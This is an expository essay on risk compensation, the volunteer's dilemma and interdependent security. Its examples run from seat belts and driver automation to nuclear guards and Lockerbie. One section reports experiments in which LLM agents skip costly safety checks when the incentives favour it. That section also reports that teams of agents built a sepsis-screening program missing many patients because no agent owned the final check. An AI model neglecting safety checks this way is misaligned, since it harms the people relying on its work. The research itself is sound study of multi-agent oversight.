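The economists Lave and Weber had suggested in 1970 that drivers might offset safety measures. Peltzman tested the idea in *The Effects of Automobile Safety Regulation* (1975), which examined the seat belts, energy-absorbing steering columns and other equipment the US government began requiring in the 1960s. Engineering studies implied that road deaths would have been about 20% higher without this equipment. Peltzman fitted a statistical model to death rates from before the rules, used it to predict death rates in the following years, and found that actual deaths were about as high as predicted. His figures over time also suggested that fewer car occupants and more pedestrians had died, as the seat-belt model predicts, but his comparison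 between states did not show this pattern.

Leon Robertson objected in 1977 that Peltzman's figures included deaths involving vehicles that the rules did not cover, such as motorcycles, which were becoming more popular. John Graham and Steven Garber found in 1984 that other reasonable versions of Peltzman's model implied that the rules had saved lives. Winston, Maheshri and Mannering (2006), in *An Exploration of the Offset Hypothesis Using Disaggregate Data*, pointed out that studies based on national or regional totals don't show who was driving the safer cars. If careful drivers buy such cars first, the equipment may appear to prevent crashes that those drivers would have avoided anyway. This bias would tend to hide risk compensation, whereas the earlier criticisms suggest that Peltzman had overestimated it.

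The psychologist Gerald Wilde made a stronger claim than Peltzman's. In his theory of risk homeostasis, set out in 1982, people have a target level of risk and adjust their behaviour to stay near it, much as a thermostat holds a room at a set temperature. If a safer car made the risk feel lower than the target, the driver would speed up until it felt as high as before. Wilde accepted that the target depends on what people expect to gain and lose by taking risks, so a bonus for accident-free driving might lower it. But seat belts or better brakes would have no lasting effect on accident losses unless they changed the target.

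A utility maximiser has no such target. The driver's level of risk results from weighing safety against speed, and it can settle at a new level when a device lets the driver give up less speed for the same safety. In the exponential example the two theories agree, because the driver's expected loss stays at *c*. With diminishing returns they disagree, since the utility maximiser keeps part of the benefit as extra safety. Peltzman estimated complete compensation for one set of rules, but his theory also allowed a partial offset, whereas Wilde's theory made full compensation the normal case.

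Most researchers reject risk homeostasis. One reason is that US road deaths per head fell by more than half between the early 1970s and the early 2010s, while cars were becoming much safer. A defender could reply that campaigns against drunk driving and other social changes had lowered the target level of risk, but if any lasting improvement counts as a change in the target, it is hard to see what evidence could refute the theory. Drivers also get little of the feedback that a thermostat needs, because most go many years without a serious crash. Winston and colleagues note that O'Neill and Williams claimed in 1998 that empirical studies had repeatedly refuted the theory.

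### Taxis, belt laws and airbags

Some of Wilde's best evidence came from a trial in Munich in the 1980s. A taxi company fitted part of its fleet with anti-lock brakes, which let a driver keep steering during hard braking, and researchers followed the fleet for three years. The taxis had 747 accidents in total, and those with anti-lock brakes did not have a lower accident rate than the others. Sensors recorded more episodes of very hard braking in the taxis with anti-lock brakes, and observers who rode as passengers saw sharper cornering and worse lane-keeping. Accidents fell later, when the company began charging drivers for part of the repairs. In the model, this charge raised *L*, which had been low for the drivers because the company paid for repairs.

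In a 2003 study of seat-belt laws, by contrast, the economists Alma Cohen and Liran Einav found no significant evidence that greater belt use made drivers more careless. They examined belt use and road deaths across the United States from 1983 to 1997. People might buckle up more where driving is more dangerous, which would make belts look less effective than they are, so Cohen and Einav used the introduction of belt laws to isolate changes in belt use that were not caused by road danger. Greater belt use reduced deaths overall, though by less than the government had estimated.

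Winston and colleagues instead followed individual drivers, combining a survey of 1,307 drivers in Washington State with the state's accident records for 1992 to 1996, when airbags and anti-lock brakes were spreading but many cars still lacked them. During those years, 271 drivers switched to a car with an airbag and 270 to one with anti-lock brakes. Married drivers were more likely to get either device, and Winston and colleagues concluded that safety-conscious people were the main buyers. To separate the effect of the device from that of the buyer, they used factors, such as insurance discounts, that should affect whether people buy a device but not whether they crash.

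They found no statistically significant effect of either device on collisions or injuries and concluded that drivers had traded the extra safety for faster trips. That conclusion goes further than the data allow. Their best estimate was that airbags reduced the chance of an evident injury by about 20%, with a standard error of 25 percentage points, so the true effect could have been anything from a reduction of well over half to a substantial increase. The sample contained only 16 accidents with an evident injury or worse. They compared the 20% estimate with a government prediction of up to 40%, but elsewhere in the paper they give 20% as the government's prediction for injuries and 40% as its upper figure for deaths. The results are consistent with both complete compensation and no compensation.

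### Collision warnings and automatic braking

Many newer cars have advanced driver-assistance systems, which warn of danger or brake automatically. Yang, Agarwal and Konana (2025), in *General Behavioral Impact of Smart System Warnings*, examined how such warnings affect driving in general, using data that a large carmaker had collected from sensors in its vehicles. Texas McCombs' *Driving Assistance Systems Could Backfire*, an account from the business school where Agarwal works, puts the sample at 195,743 vehicles sold in 2018 and 2019. Compared with cars without these systems, and after adjusting for other vehicle features and the drivers' demographics, the daily number of risky events changed as follows:

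| Warning system | Hard braking | Speeding |
|---|---|---|
| Blind-spot detection | −6.76% | −9.34% |
| Lane-departure and forward-collision warnings | +5.65% | +5.34% |

Both effects grew with time. With each additional month of use, drivers with blind-spot detection sped 0.40% less often, while those with lane-departure warnings sped 0.32% more often.

Yang and colleagues attribute the difference to urgency. A lane or collision warning calls for an immediate, automatic reaction, which leaves little room for learning, while a blind-spot warning gives the driver time to think and form better habits. This is plausible, but sensors don't record how drivers think. Another explanation, based on Hoy and Polborn's distinction, is that a lane warning could replace the driver's attention, while a blind-spot warning could make checking the mirror more useful. The speeding figures are better evidence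 of risk compensation than the braking figures, since hard braking after a collision warning may be what the designers intended.

The average may hide large differences between drivers. *Are car safety systems associated with more speeding violations?* (2023) used national records from Israel to look for a link between three safety systems and a year's speeding tickets. Cars with the systems had more tickets, but once the analysis accounted for drivers' other traffic violations, the effect was evident only among drivers prone to breaking the rules.

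Drivers can speed more without crashing more if the system prevents enough crashes. *AI at the Wheel* (Maheshri, Winston and Wu, 2026) measured crashes directly, using every vehicle registered in Texas from 2010 to 2018 and every police-reported accident. It compared versions of the same model, since carmakers usually introduced the systems on expensive versions first. On the Acura MDX, for example, the top version gained them in 2015 and the middle version in 2018, while the cheapest lacked them throughout the period. The comparison is fair as long as the people who bought the top version in the year it gained the systems were not unusually careful or reckless. Data on more than 200,000 vehicle owners showed no sign that they were.

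The systems reduced single-vehicle accidents by 14%, multi-vehicle accidents by 11% and fatal single-vehicle accidents by about a third. The miles people drove did not change detectably. For fatal multi-vehicle accidents, the best estimate was close to zero, but the data were consistent with anything from a 22% reduction to a 28% increase. This leaves partly open whether the systems' users endanger other people.

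Because these figures come from real driving, they already include any risk compensation. They are hard to reconcile with complete compensation, but they don't show how much of the safety benefit partial compensation removed. Under the diminishing-returns version of the model, a fall of 11 to 14% would mean the systems could have prevented about 21 to 26% of accidents if nobody had changed how they drove. An earlier draft by Maheshri and colleagues estimated much larger reductions, of over 50% for all accidents and nearly two thirds for fatal ones.

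The two studies are compatible. Yang and colleagues estimate that the increase in hard braking reduces the collision-prevention benefit of lane and forward-collision warnings by 1.71%, and the increase in speeding reduces it by 1.66%. If these estimates are right, drivers with these warnings take more risks but lose only a small part of the protection.

### Cars that steer while the driver watches

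Partially automated (Level 2) systems steer and control speed for long stretches, but the driver is still the safeguard, who has to keep watching and take over when the system can't cope. *Driver Adaptation to Partially Automated Driving in Urban Environments* reports that about 28% of newly registered vehicles worldwide had such a system in 2024, and that any safety benefit depends on the driver continuing to monitor it.

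Research by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American insurers fund, and its sister organisation found that features that warn drivers or intervene in an emergency reduce insurance claims. The research has so far found little evidence that partial automation prevents crashes.

Speeding may be part of the explanation. *Speeding Behavior While Using Adaptive Cruise Control and Lane Centering* (Monfort, Reagan and colleagues, 2021) compared driving with these features on and off. Adaptive cruise control holds a speed that the driver selects and slows down for traffic ahead. The probability of speeding was 77% in manual driving, 95% with adaptive cruise control and 96% when lane centring was also on. When drivers sped, they exceeded the limit by about 7 mph with the features on and 6 mph with them off. Claims Journal's *Adaptive Cruise Control Raises Crash Risks, U.S.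 Study Finds* (2021) reported that the study followed 40 drivers in the Boston area for four weeks, and that the higher speeds implied a 10% greater risk of a fatal crash. That figure reflects the speeds drivers chose and does not subtract any crashes the system prevents.

*The Impact of Electrification and Partial Automation on Driver Speeding Behavior* (Gershon, Noonan and Lenneman, 2025) found a similar pattern with newer systems. The researchers recorded 24 people driving for a month each, half in a Tesla Model 3 with Autopilot and half in a Cadillac CT6 with Super Cruise, for about 38,000 miles in total. On motorways and similar roads, periods of speeding lasted nearly three times as long with the automation on as in manual driving, and drivers exceeded the limit by slightly more.

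Some of this could happen without any change in how much risk people will accept. A system that holds a steady 5 mph over the limit produces one long period of speeding, while a driver controlling the pedal might drift above and below the limit and produce several short ones. Drivers may also turn the automation on when the road is clear and they would have driven fast anyway. The study had 24 drivers, who chose when to use the automation, so it can't separate these explanations from risk compensation.

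The evidence on attention is broader. Cretch, Spray and colleagues (2026) reviewed 59 studies of Level 2 systems for the UK Department for Transport in *Evidence review exploring human factors in Advanced Driver Assistance Systems*. The studies included simulator experiments, surveys and on-road research. Drivers often overestimated what the systems could do and did not fully understand their own responsibilities. They were also less attentive and less aware of their surroundings than when driving manually. In *Are Drivers More Distracted with Level 2 Automated Technologies?*, Klauer, Dunn and colleagues (2026) found from recordings of everyday driving that people tend to shift their attention away from the road when the automation is on.

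Inattention matters so much here because a crash often requires both the system and the driver to miss a hazard, just as the *Challenger* disaster required both seals to fail. Suppose an upgrade halves the number of hazards the system misses, but drivers who notice the improvement become twice as likely to be looking away at any moment. The number of hazards that both miss is then unchanged. It could even rise if the system tends to fail when hazards are also hard for people to see, such as in darkness.

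The US National Transportation Safety Board (2026) reported on two crashes involving partial automation, in San Antonio and Philadelphia. In both, records showed that neither the driver nor the system braked or steered just before impact. In one crash, the drivers of two other cars died, while the driver of the Ford had minor injuries. The investigators also identified alcohol as a safety issue, so misplaced trust in the automation was at most part of the cause. They criticised the limits of the systems that check whether a driver is paying attention. Cretch and colleagues report that several studies recommend improving these systems with cameras that track the driver's eyes and head, and sensors that detect hands on the wheel.

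## Inspectors who know that someone else is also checking

Unlike a car's automatic brake, which works the same way whether or not the driver is watching the road, an inspector may check a part less carefully after learning that a colleague will check it too. If both inspectors reason this way, each relies on a colleague who is also relying on them. In *Volunteer's Dilemma*, Diekmann (1985) modeled this problem as a simple game and connected it to diffusion of responsibility, the tendency to leave a task undone because somebody else could do it.

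### The volunteer's dilemma

Suppose *N* inspectors can each check the same part. An inspector who checks loses *c*, and if nobody checks, every inspector loses *L*, which is larger than *c*. One check is enough to protect everyone from losing *L*. An inspector working alone will always check, because losing *c* is better than losing *L*.

An inspector with colleagues loses *c* by checking and an expected *L* × P(no colleague checks) by skipping. Skipping is therefore better if the chance that a colleague checks is above 1 − *c*/*L*. With *c* = 1 and *L* = 10, the threshold belief is 90%.

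The game has *N* equilibria in which exactly one inspector checks and the others rely on that person. These work perfectly, but the inspectors need some way to settle who it will be. If they are all in the same position and can't talk, the natural prediction is the equilibrium in which they all behave alike, each skipping the check with the same probability *s*. An inspector will leave the choice to chance only if checking and skipping are equally good, which requires

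*c* = *L* × *s*^(*N*−1)

so that

*s* = (*c*/*L*)^(1/(*N*−1))

The probability that nobody checks is *s* multiplied by itself *N* times, or (*c*/*L*)^(*N*/(*N*−1)). With *c* = 1 and *L* = 10:

| Inspectors | Each skips with probability | Average number of checks | Nobody checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 1.0 | 0% |
| 2 | 10% | 1.8 | 1.0% |
| 3 | 32% | 2.1 | 3.2% |
| 10 | 77% | 2.3 | 7.7% |
| 100 | 98% | 2.3 | 9.8% |

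Adding inspectors raises the average number of checks, but it also raises the chance that there are none. However many colleagues an inspector has, the chance that all of them skip must equal the 10% threshold, because otherwise the inspector would have a definite reason to check or to skip. The chance that nobody checks is this 10% multiplied by the inspector's own chance of skipping, and that chance of skipping rises towards 100% as the group grows.

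(The inspectors don't have to toss coins. It is enough that some are busier than others on a given day and that colleagues can't tell which.)

Each inspector expects to lose *c* in this equilibrium, the same as by checking every time, so nobody gains from having colleagues. Much of the trouble comes from inspectors ignoring each other's losses. If each of ten inspectors counted the losses of all ten, they would skip with probability 60% instead of 77%, and the chance that nobody checks would fall from 7.7% to 0.6%. Requiring only one of the volunteers to do the job helps less. *Single-payer Volunteers' Dilemma* (Bergstrom, 2012) showed that the chance of having no volunteer still rises with group size under this rule when people volunteer anonymously.

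### Volunteering in the laboratory

Psychologists had been studying similar behaviour since the 1960s. In an experiment by John Darley and Bibb Latané, an assistant faked a seizure, and participants were less likely to report it when they believed more people were present. But each group contained only one real participant, so the experiment couldn't show whether a victim was less likely to get help from a larger group. Even if each person is less likely to act, a larger group may be more likely to include someone who does.

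Goeree, Holt and Smith (2017), in *An Experimental Examination of the Volunteer's Dilemma*, tested Diekmann's game with groups of 2 to 12 people, who played 20 rounds for money. Individuals volunteered less often in larger groups, as the equilibrium predicts. But larger groups had at least one volunteer more often, contrary to the prediction.

Goeree and colleagues explain this with quantal response equilibrium, in which people usually choose the better option but sometimes choose the other, by mistake or for private reasons. In a large group, a little extra volunteering by each person greatly lowers the chance that nobody volunteers. If ten inspectors each check 30% of the time, rather than the predicted 23%, the chance that nobody checks falls from 7.7% to 2.8%.

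*Yes, I'll do it* (Kopányi-Peuker, 2018) reports a larger test in which 648 people each made one decision. Everyone in a group received €10 if at least one member volunteered, and volunteering cost either €5 or €8. The predicted figures below come from the equilibrium formula.

| Group size | Volunteered at €5 | Predicted | Volunteered at €8 | Predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 31% | 29% | 20% | 11% |
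| 15 | 20% | 5% | 11% | 2% |
| 39 | 23% | 2% | 23% | 0.6% |
| About 100 | 21% | 0.7% | 18% | 0.2% |

Every group of 15 or more had at least one volunteer. The only groups without one were groups of three, of which 67% had a volunteer at the lower cost and 41% at the higher. There was only one group of 39 and one of about 100 at each cost, but the pattern is clear enough. About a fifth of people volunteered whatever the group size, so a large group was very likely to have at least one volunteer.

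Ambiguity might also explain this. People who have no idea how likely strangers are to volunteer may give extra weight to the possibility that nobody will, much as a maxmin agent would. Guha (2020), in *Revisiting the volunteer's dilemma*, shows that with some ambiguity aversion, large groups contain some people who always volunteer and others who never do, so at least one person is certain to volunteer.

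Being able to wait doesn't solve the problem. In an experiment that Kopányi-Peuker describes, groups of three had two minutes in which any member could pay for a benefit to all. Someone volunteered in about 84% of the groups, but in roughly two-thirds of those groups the volunteer acted only at the last moment.

These results are reassuring about large groups of strangers who face an unfamiliar choice once or a few times, with the payoffs written in front of them. Inspectors, however, do the same job every day and can learn how reliable their colleagues are.

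### Double checks by people and robots

Real inspectors also choose how thoroughly to check. Suppose that only the total number of checks matters, and that each check is less useful than the one before. An inspector who bears the full loss from a failure will keep checking until another check isn't worth the effort. If a second inspector has the same stake and each check takes them the same effort, both will want to stop at the same total, whoever made the earlier checks. Together they will make only as many checks as one would have made alone.

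In *Monitoring and cross-checking automation*, Cymek, Jahn and Manzey had 36 participants work in a simulated control room for a chemical plant, where one of their tasks was to cross-check a highly reliable automated process. In one condition participants worked alone. In the other, the researchers told them that a crewmate was monitoring the same process and shared responsibility for it. Those with a crewmate made significantly fewer checks, and the two crew members' combined total was not significantly different from that of one person working alone. The study was too small to rule out a moderate benefit from the second person, but two people clearly didn't make twice as many checks as one.

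Social loafing is psychologists' term for people putting less effort into a task in a team than they would alone. It tends to be stronger when nobody can tell who contributed what, when a colleague is doing well, and when the colleague's work makes one's own redundant. All three conditions are common in double checks.

*Lean back or lean in?* (Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch, 2023) looked for the same effect with a robot as the colleague. Forty-two students searched 320 images of circuit boards for cracks, scratches and soldering faults. Some worked alone, while others double-checked boards on which defects had already been marked, supposedly by a robot arm whose inspection was in fact simulated. For the first three-quarters of the task the marks were perfect. In the last quarter the robot missed five defects. Students working with it found 3.3 of these on average, while students working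 alone found 4.2.

Students in both groups spent about the same time on each board and uncovered about the same area of it. They also reported working about equally hard and feeling about equally responsible. The researchers suggest that those with the robot were looking without really seeing. If so, a manager who monitored the time spent on each check would not notice the problem.

The evidence is not strong. The reported p-value of 0.029 appears to be one-sided, and a two-sided test would give about 0.07. The result also doesn't have to mean that students were less motivated. Those working alone saw unmarked defects throughout the session, while those with the robot had seen 240 images without an unmarked defect, and people tend to miss things they rarely encounter. Paying less attention may even have been sensible, since the robot had until then caught all 72 defects.

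The double check was still worth having. The robot missed about 5% of all defects. If its human partner missed a third of those, both would miss about 1.8% of all defects. A partner as alert as the students working alone would have reduced this to 0.8%. But those students missed about 20% of defects overall, so a robot followed by a rather inattentive person would still miss far fewer defects than an attentive person working alone.

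In an earlier experiment, Cymek and Manzey (2022) had participants check the quality of chemical products after a partner had checked them. Participants who saw that the partner made almost no mistakes checked less and less often, and missed more of the partner's few errors than people who worked alone did.

### Can extra guards make a nuclear site less safe?

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, many experts urged the United States to put more guards at its nuclear facilities. The political scientist Scott Sagan warned in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) that extra guards could reduce security in three ways:

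- **Insiders.** Each new guard might be working for the attackers. Sagan compared this to adding engines to an aircraft, which makes it less likely that every engine will stop but more likely that one will catch fire and destroy the plane. This resembles a common-cause failure, because one component can defeat all the others.
- **Shirking.** Guards may be less vigilant if they expect others to respond.
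- **Overcompensation.** Managers who feel better protected may take more risks, which is risk compensation by an organisation.

The worry about insiders has some support outside the nuclear industry. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats* cites a database in which guards were responsible for 41% of insider thefts at guarded non-nuclear sites. That figure leaves out the thefts that guards prevented, so it doesn't show that those sites would have been safer with fewer guards.

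Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, replied that Sagan had shown a need to think carefully about the number of guards, and had not shown that more guards would fail to help. Much of the disagreement is about how quickly shirking grows. In Sagan's illustration, a single guard is 75% effective, and each additional guard takes 15 percentage points off the effectiveness of every guard. Bunn kept the 75% but supposed instead that each addition multiplies every guard's effectiveness by 0.85, or by 0.95. If one effective guard is enough and guards fail independently, the chance of stopping an attack is:

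| Guards | Subtract 15 points | Multiply by 0.85 | Multiply by 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 84% | 87% | 92% |
| 3 | 83% | 90% | 97% |
| 5 | 56% | 92% | 99% |
| 6 | 0% | 91% | 99% |
| 10 | 0% | 85% | over 99% |

Under Sagan's assumption, the best number of guards is two, and six are useless. Bunn thought this implausible because many sites employ large guard forces, and the people who run them evidently don't believe that having a handful of guards makes each one useless. But he had no data for his own curves either.

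Bunn also gave reasons why each guard might become more effective as numbers grow. Guards at some American plants had told interviewers that they would probably run from an attack, because they felt hopelessly outgunned and expected their colleagues to run too. They might fight if there were enough of them to win. In this respect guards are strategic complements, and the volunteer's dilemma, in which one volunteer is enough, is the wrong model. A larger force can also ensure that nobody handles critical tasks alone, and one traitor among twenty guards is less dangerous than one among five.

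Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, simulated Sagan's three mechanisms. Insiders could make extra guards counterproductive, especially if the site's ability to supervise guards did not grow with the number of guards. Shirking wasted resources and made the insider problem worse. Overcompensation did no harm by itself but left the site more vulnerable to insiders. The simulation shows that Sagan's argument is coherent, but Ghaffarzadegan assumed the strength of each effect.

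Bunn proposed measuring it instead. American nuclear sites already hold mock attacks with weapons similar to those in laser tag, which could be used to measure how a guard force's performance varies with its size. But guards know when they are being tested, so the results would probably understate shirking. At a 2017 panel hosted by CISAC, the security centre at Stanford University, Sagan recalled that the exchange had made both men realise how little good empirical work there was on insider threats. They later produced a book on the subject together.

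### AI agents that can pay to check

Language models increasingly work as agents, carrying out tasks by running software and exchanging messages, often in teams. Checking another agent's work takes time and computing power, and the benefit may go mostly to others. Economists call this moral hazard in teams, where an agent bears the full burden of effort that others can't observe but receives only part of what that effort produces.

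Malenfant (2026), in *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models*, built a game to see how models handle this. An agent can keep a reward of 0.35 for a task of its own, or give it up and pay a cost *k* to find out which option in another agent's case is unsafe. In one experiment, scripted partners ensured that the team succeeded if the agent checked and failed otherwise. Success was worth 1 to the team, of which the agent received a share *a*. Checking was therefore good for the agent only if

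*a* > 0.35 + *k*

although it was good for the team as a whole even when the agent's share was smaller than this.

Each model made 3,015 decisions across nine values of *k*. GPT-5.6 Sol never checked when its share was just too small for checking to increase its payoff, and always checked when its share was just large enough. Nemotron-3 Ultra checked in none of 405 decisions just below that threshold and in 404 of 405 just above it. Claude Fable 5 checked almost regardless of its share, including in 97.9% of the decisions in which checking reduced its payoff. It correctly identified the option with the higher payoff every time it was asked, so arithmetic errors don't explain this behavior. In its written explanations, it sometimes acknowledged the loss and gave priority to keeping the other agent from an unsafe choice.

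Claude Opus 4.8 was harder to classify because it checked in only 14.8% of decisions just below the boundary, but in 46.3% of all decisions in which checking wasn't worthwhile.

Malenfant also ran the full game, in which two agents could each check the other's case. If both check, each receives 0.65 − *k*, where *k* is the cost of checking. If neither does, each receives 0.35, so the pair does better when both check as long as *k* is below 0.30. But once *k* is above 0.15, an agent whose partner is going to check does better for itself by not checking. Sol checked 99% of the time when *k* was 0.15, 70% at 0.30 and only 4% at 0.40. Sol responded to incentives, but its behaviour fits the pair's interests better than its own. Fable 5, which had checked readily when its partner followed a script, checked only 6% of the time in this game when *k* was 0.15.

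No agent in this game could rely on another to make the same check, so the results show whether models will give something up to protect another agent, but not whether they check less when there is a second inspector.

### AI teams in which nobody owns the final check

*AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared teams of agents with single agents on 12 consulting and software tasks. The teams were better at achieving business goals but worse at following ethical guidelines. Agents working on a narrow part of a problem overlooked constraints on the whole problem, and well-behaved agents failed to correct the others.

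Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) investigated why in *Aligning AI Teams*. In their main experiment, agents had to write a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. They were told to make it catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient. No program could do both, so the agents had to choose between safety and staying within budget. Either one agent worked alone or a manager divided the job among eight coders. Every agent in a team ran on the same Claude model. The researchers ran each arrangement about 30 times per model.

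For Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the sepsis detection rate was about 59 percentage points lower in programs built by teams than in those built by a single agent. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.6 and 36 for Opus 4.7, but only 1 to 5 points for the other two models. In a second task, building a news recommender that avoids misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, while the other models had gaps of 12 to 17.

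Srinivasan and colleagues then tried various ways of organising the teams. The figures below are average improvements in the safety score over the ordinary team, in percentage points, across all five models:

| Arrangement | Sepsis | News recommender |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | +24.1 | +12.4 |
| Group chat | +12.5 | +4.3 |
| Written safety specification | +15.2 | +5.3 |
| One coder as safety lead | +26.4 | +1.5 |
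| Safety lead and specification | +31.8 | +8.5 |

The safety lead was responsible for the safety of the whole program and could change any part of it. Appointing one was enough to close the average gap on the sepsis task but made almost no difference on the recommender. Combining the lead with a written specification worked most reliably. Having agents review each other's work did not reliably help, even when reviewers had instructions to look for safety problems in the whole system.

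To see what had gone wrong in the ordinary teams, the researchers had another model read the agents' records. On the sepsis task, teams were less likely than single agents to test the finished program on real data, notice that it was missing patients, or try to fix it. Differences in these three behaviours statistically accounted for 84% of the gap on that task, but only 16% on the recommender task, where the effect was not statistically significant. Even the 84% does not prove causation, because the researchers randomly assigned agents to teams but did not assign these behaviours.

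Appointing a safety lead can bring a group to one of the good equilibria of the volunteer's dilemma, in which a known person checks and everybody else can safely rely on that person. Differences between people may have the same effect even when nobody is appointed. Diekmann and Przepiorka (2018) argue in *Heterogeneous Groups Overcome the Diffusion of Responsibility Problem in the Volunteer's Dilemma* that unequal groups can solve the problem. One plausible reason is that everyone can see who would find it easiest to act.

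### Incentives or human habits?

The coders on the sepsis task had no obvious reward for skipping a test, so the calculation behind the volunteer's dilemma doesn't explain why they did. They might have picked up the habit from human writing, in which people often assume that someone else will deal with a problem. Or they might have been following instructions. Srinivasan and colleagues point out that developers train models to stay within their assigned task, and that an agent that ignored those limits could be dangerous in other ways.

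One result suggests that narrow instructions are only part of the explanation. In another arrangement, every coder had instructions to take personal responsibility for the safety of the whole system and to fix any problem, whoever had caused it. Giving every coder this duty did not reliably close the gap on the sepsis task, but giving it to just one coder usually did. That looks more like diffusion of responsibility, although the manager was still dividing the work into separate pieces.

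Other experiments have found both similarities and differences between LLMs and people in groups. *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One* (2025) found that models, like people, became more willing to endorse harming one person for the greater good after discussing a dilemma in a group. *High Volatility and Action Bias Distinguish LLMs from Humans in Group Coordination* (2026) studied a game in which group members adjust their guesses to reach a target together. As human groups grew, more players kept the same guess throughout, which made it easier for the rest to coordinate, but no AI agent ever kept its guess fixed.

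Models also do not always respond to incentives. In *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (2026), agents could contribute to a common fund to avert a possible collective loss. Most models paid roughly an equal share at every level of risk, even when there was no risk and so nothing to gain by paying.

On this evidence, Sol and Nemotron responded closely to incentives in Malenfant's scripted game, while most models in the common-fund experiment seemed to follow a fixed rule. These patterns may not hold in other settings. Fable 5 went from nearly always checking to hardly ever checking when its partner stopped following a script, and Mythos Preview had the largest team gap on one of Srinivasan's tasks and the smallest on the other. A developer who wants to know whether a team of agents will check its own work therefore has to test that team on the kind of task it will do.

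## Airlines that carry bags screened by other airlines

On 21 December 1988 a bomb destroyed Pan Am flight 103 over the Scottish town of Lockerbie, killing all 259 people on board and 11 on the ground. In the later murder trial, *Her Majesty's Advocate v Abdelbaset Ali Mohmed Al Megrahi*, the judges of the High Court of Justiciary concluded that the bomb had left Malta in an unaccompanied suitcase. They found that Air Malta carried the suitcase to Frankfurt and Pan Am carried it to London, where it went into the hold of flight 103.

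An airline that accepts bags from other airlines can screen everything its own passengers check in and still carry a bomb that another airline failed to find. Kunreuther and Heal (2002) modeled this problem in *Interdependent Security*, citing Lockerbie. They call a situation interdependent security when each agent's risk depends on other agents' precautions as well as its own. A plane is safe only if every airline whose bags it carries has screened them, whereas in the volunteer's dilemma one check protected everybody.

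The Lockerbie bombing matches the model less closely than its creators suggest. The model assumes that an airline has no time to examine transferred bags, and Kunreuther and Heal wrote that nobody inspected the suitcase at Frankfurt or Heathrow. Their *Game Theory and Interdependencies* adds that people at both airports assumed someone had inspected it at its origin. But the court found that Pan Am's practice at Frankfurt was to x-ray bags from other airlines. Pan Am did not check that the bags' owners had boarded. In March 1988 one of its security chiefs had asked head office whether this check was necessary now that they had x-ray machines, and head office replied that an aircraft should leave without the passenger if staff had x-rayed the bag. So Pan Am was relying on its own x-rays as well as on other airlines.

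The route is an inference from baggage records, and the defence argued that someone could have planted the bomb at Heathrow. Five judges refused a posthumous appeal by the one man convicted (Judiciary of Scotland, *Megrahi decision summary*, 2021). More evidence may emerge at the American trial of the alleged bomb-maker, which a judge postponed because of new evidence (CBS News, *Judge postpones U.S. trial for Libyan man*). The trial is now due to start in 2027 (Combs, *Lockerbie bombing suspect's trial to start in 2027*, 2026).

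### Two airlines

Suppose two airlines exchange bags. Screening costs an airline *c* and finds every bomb among the bags it checks in. If it doesn't screen, one of those bags destroys the airline's own plane with probability *p*, causing a loss *L*, or the partner's plane with probability *q*.

If the partner screens, an airline's only danger comes from its own bags. Screening costs *c* and saves an expected *pL*, so it pays when

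*c* < *pL*

If the partner doesn't screen, an airline that screens expects to lose *c* + *qL*. An airline that doesn't screen expects to lose *pL* + (1 − *p*)*qL*, where the factor (1 − *p*) is there because a plane can blow up only once. Screening now pays only when

*c* < *p*(1 − *q*)*L*

With *p* = 0.1, *q* = 0.2 and *L* = 1,000, the limits are 100 and 80. If *c* is 90, an airline's expected costs are:

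| | Partner screens | Partner doesn't screen |
|---|---|---|
| Airline screens | 90 | 290 |
| Airline doesn't screen | 100 | 280 |

Screening is less valuable to the airline when its partner doesn't screen. Even if the airline finds a bomb in its own bags, it still loses the plane if a bag from the partner contains another, which happens with probability 0.2.

The airlines are in equilibrium if both screen or if neither does. If *r* is the probability that the other airline screens, screening saves an airline 80 + 20*r* on average, so at a cost of 90 it should screen only if *r* is above 50%. The threshold falls to 25% if screening costs 85 and rises to 75% if it costs 95, the cost in Kunreuther and Heal's example.

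Each airline's expected cost is 90 in the equilibrium where both screen and 280 in the one where neither does. An airline's own decision changes its expected cost by at most 10, while its partner's decision changes it by at least 180. When neither screens, an airline would therefore gain a great deal by persuading its partner to screen, even though it would gain nothing by starting alone.

### Would an airline's beliefs really matter?

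The gap between the two limits is *pqL*, which is large in this example only because bombs are so common. If *p* and *q* are instead each one in a million per flight and losing a plane costs $1 billion (again, invented numbers), screening is worth $1,000 a flight if the partner screens and a tenth of a cent less if it doesn't. An airline's belief about its partner would then almost never affect its decision. Even over a longer period in which *q* was one in 100, a partner that didn't screen would lower the limit by only 1%.

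At these probabilities, the airlines are much more likely to face a different problem, a prisoner's dilemma. The two airlines together are better off screening as long as it costs each of them less than about $2,000 a flight, but neither will willingly pay more than $1,000, because half the benefit goes to the other. At a cost of $1,500, each does better by not screening whatever the other does, although both would gain if both screened. Becoming more confident in its partner would therefore not lead an airline to start screening.

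Brookings' *interdependent security implications for homeland security policy and other areas* argues that the price of x-ray and explosive-detection equipment discouraged some airlines from buying it, and that knowing other airlines weren't investing could settle their decision. If the chance of a bomb was anywhere near as low as one in a million, the price was probably the main reason they didn't buy.

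### From airlines to computer networks

Beliefs about others matter much more when one failure can spread to everyone. A dangerous bag can destroy only one plane, but a virus that enters a network through one unprotected computer can copy itself to all the others. Kunreuther and Heal compare the two cases by asking how much an agent gains from protecting itself when none of the others is protected. The table shows this as a share of what protection would be worth if all the others had it too, with *q* at 0.1:

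| Number of agents | Airlines | Computers |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 90% | 90% |
| 10 | 90% | 39% |
| 50 | 90% | 0.6% |
| 100 | 90% | 0.003% |

For computers the share is (1 − *q*)^(*n*−1), where *n* is the number of machines, because protection helps only if none of the other *n* − 1 machines passes on a virus. This share shrinks towards zero as the network grows, so at any positive price, protection isn't worth buying in a large enough network unless others have bought it. Even if *q* is only one in 1,000, a network of 1,000 unprotected machines reduces the incentive to 37% of its original size, while airlines with the same *q* keep 99.9% of theirs.

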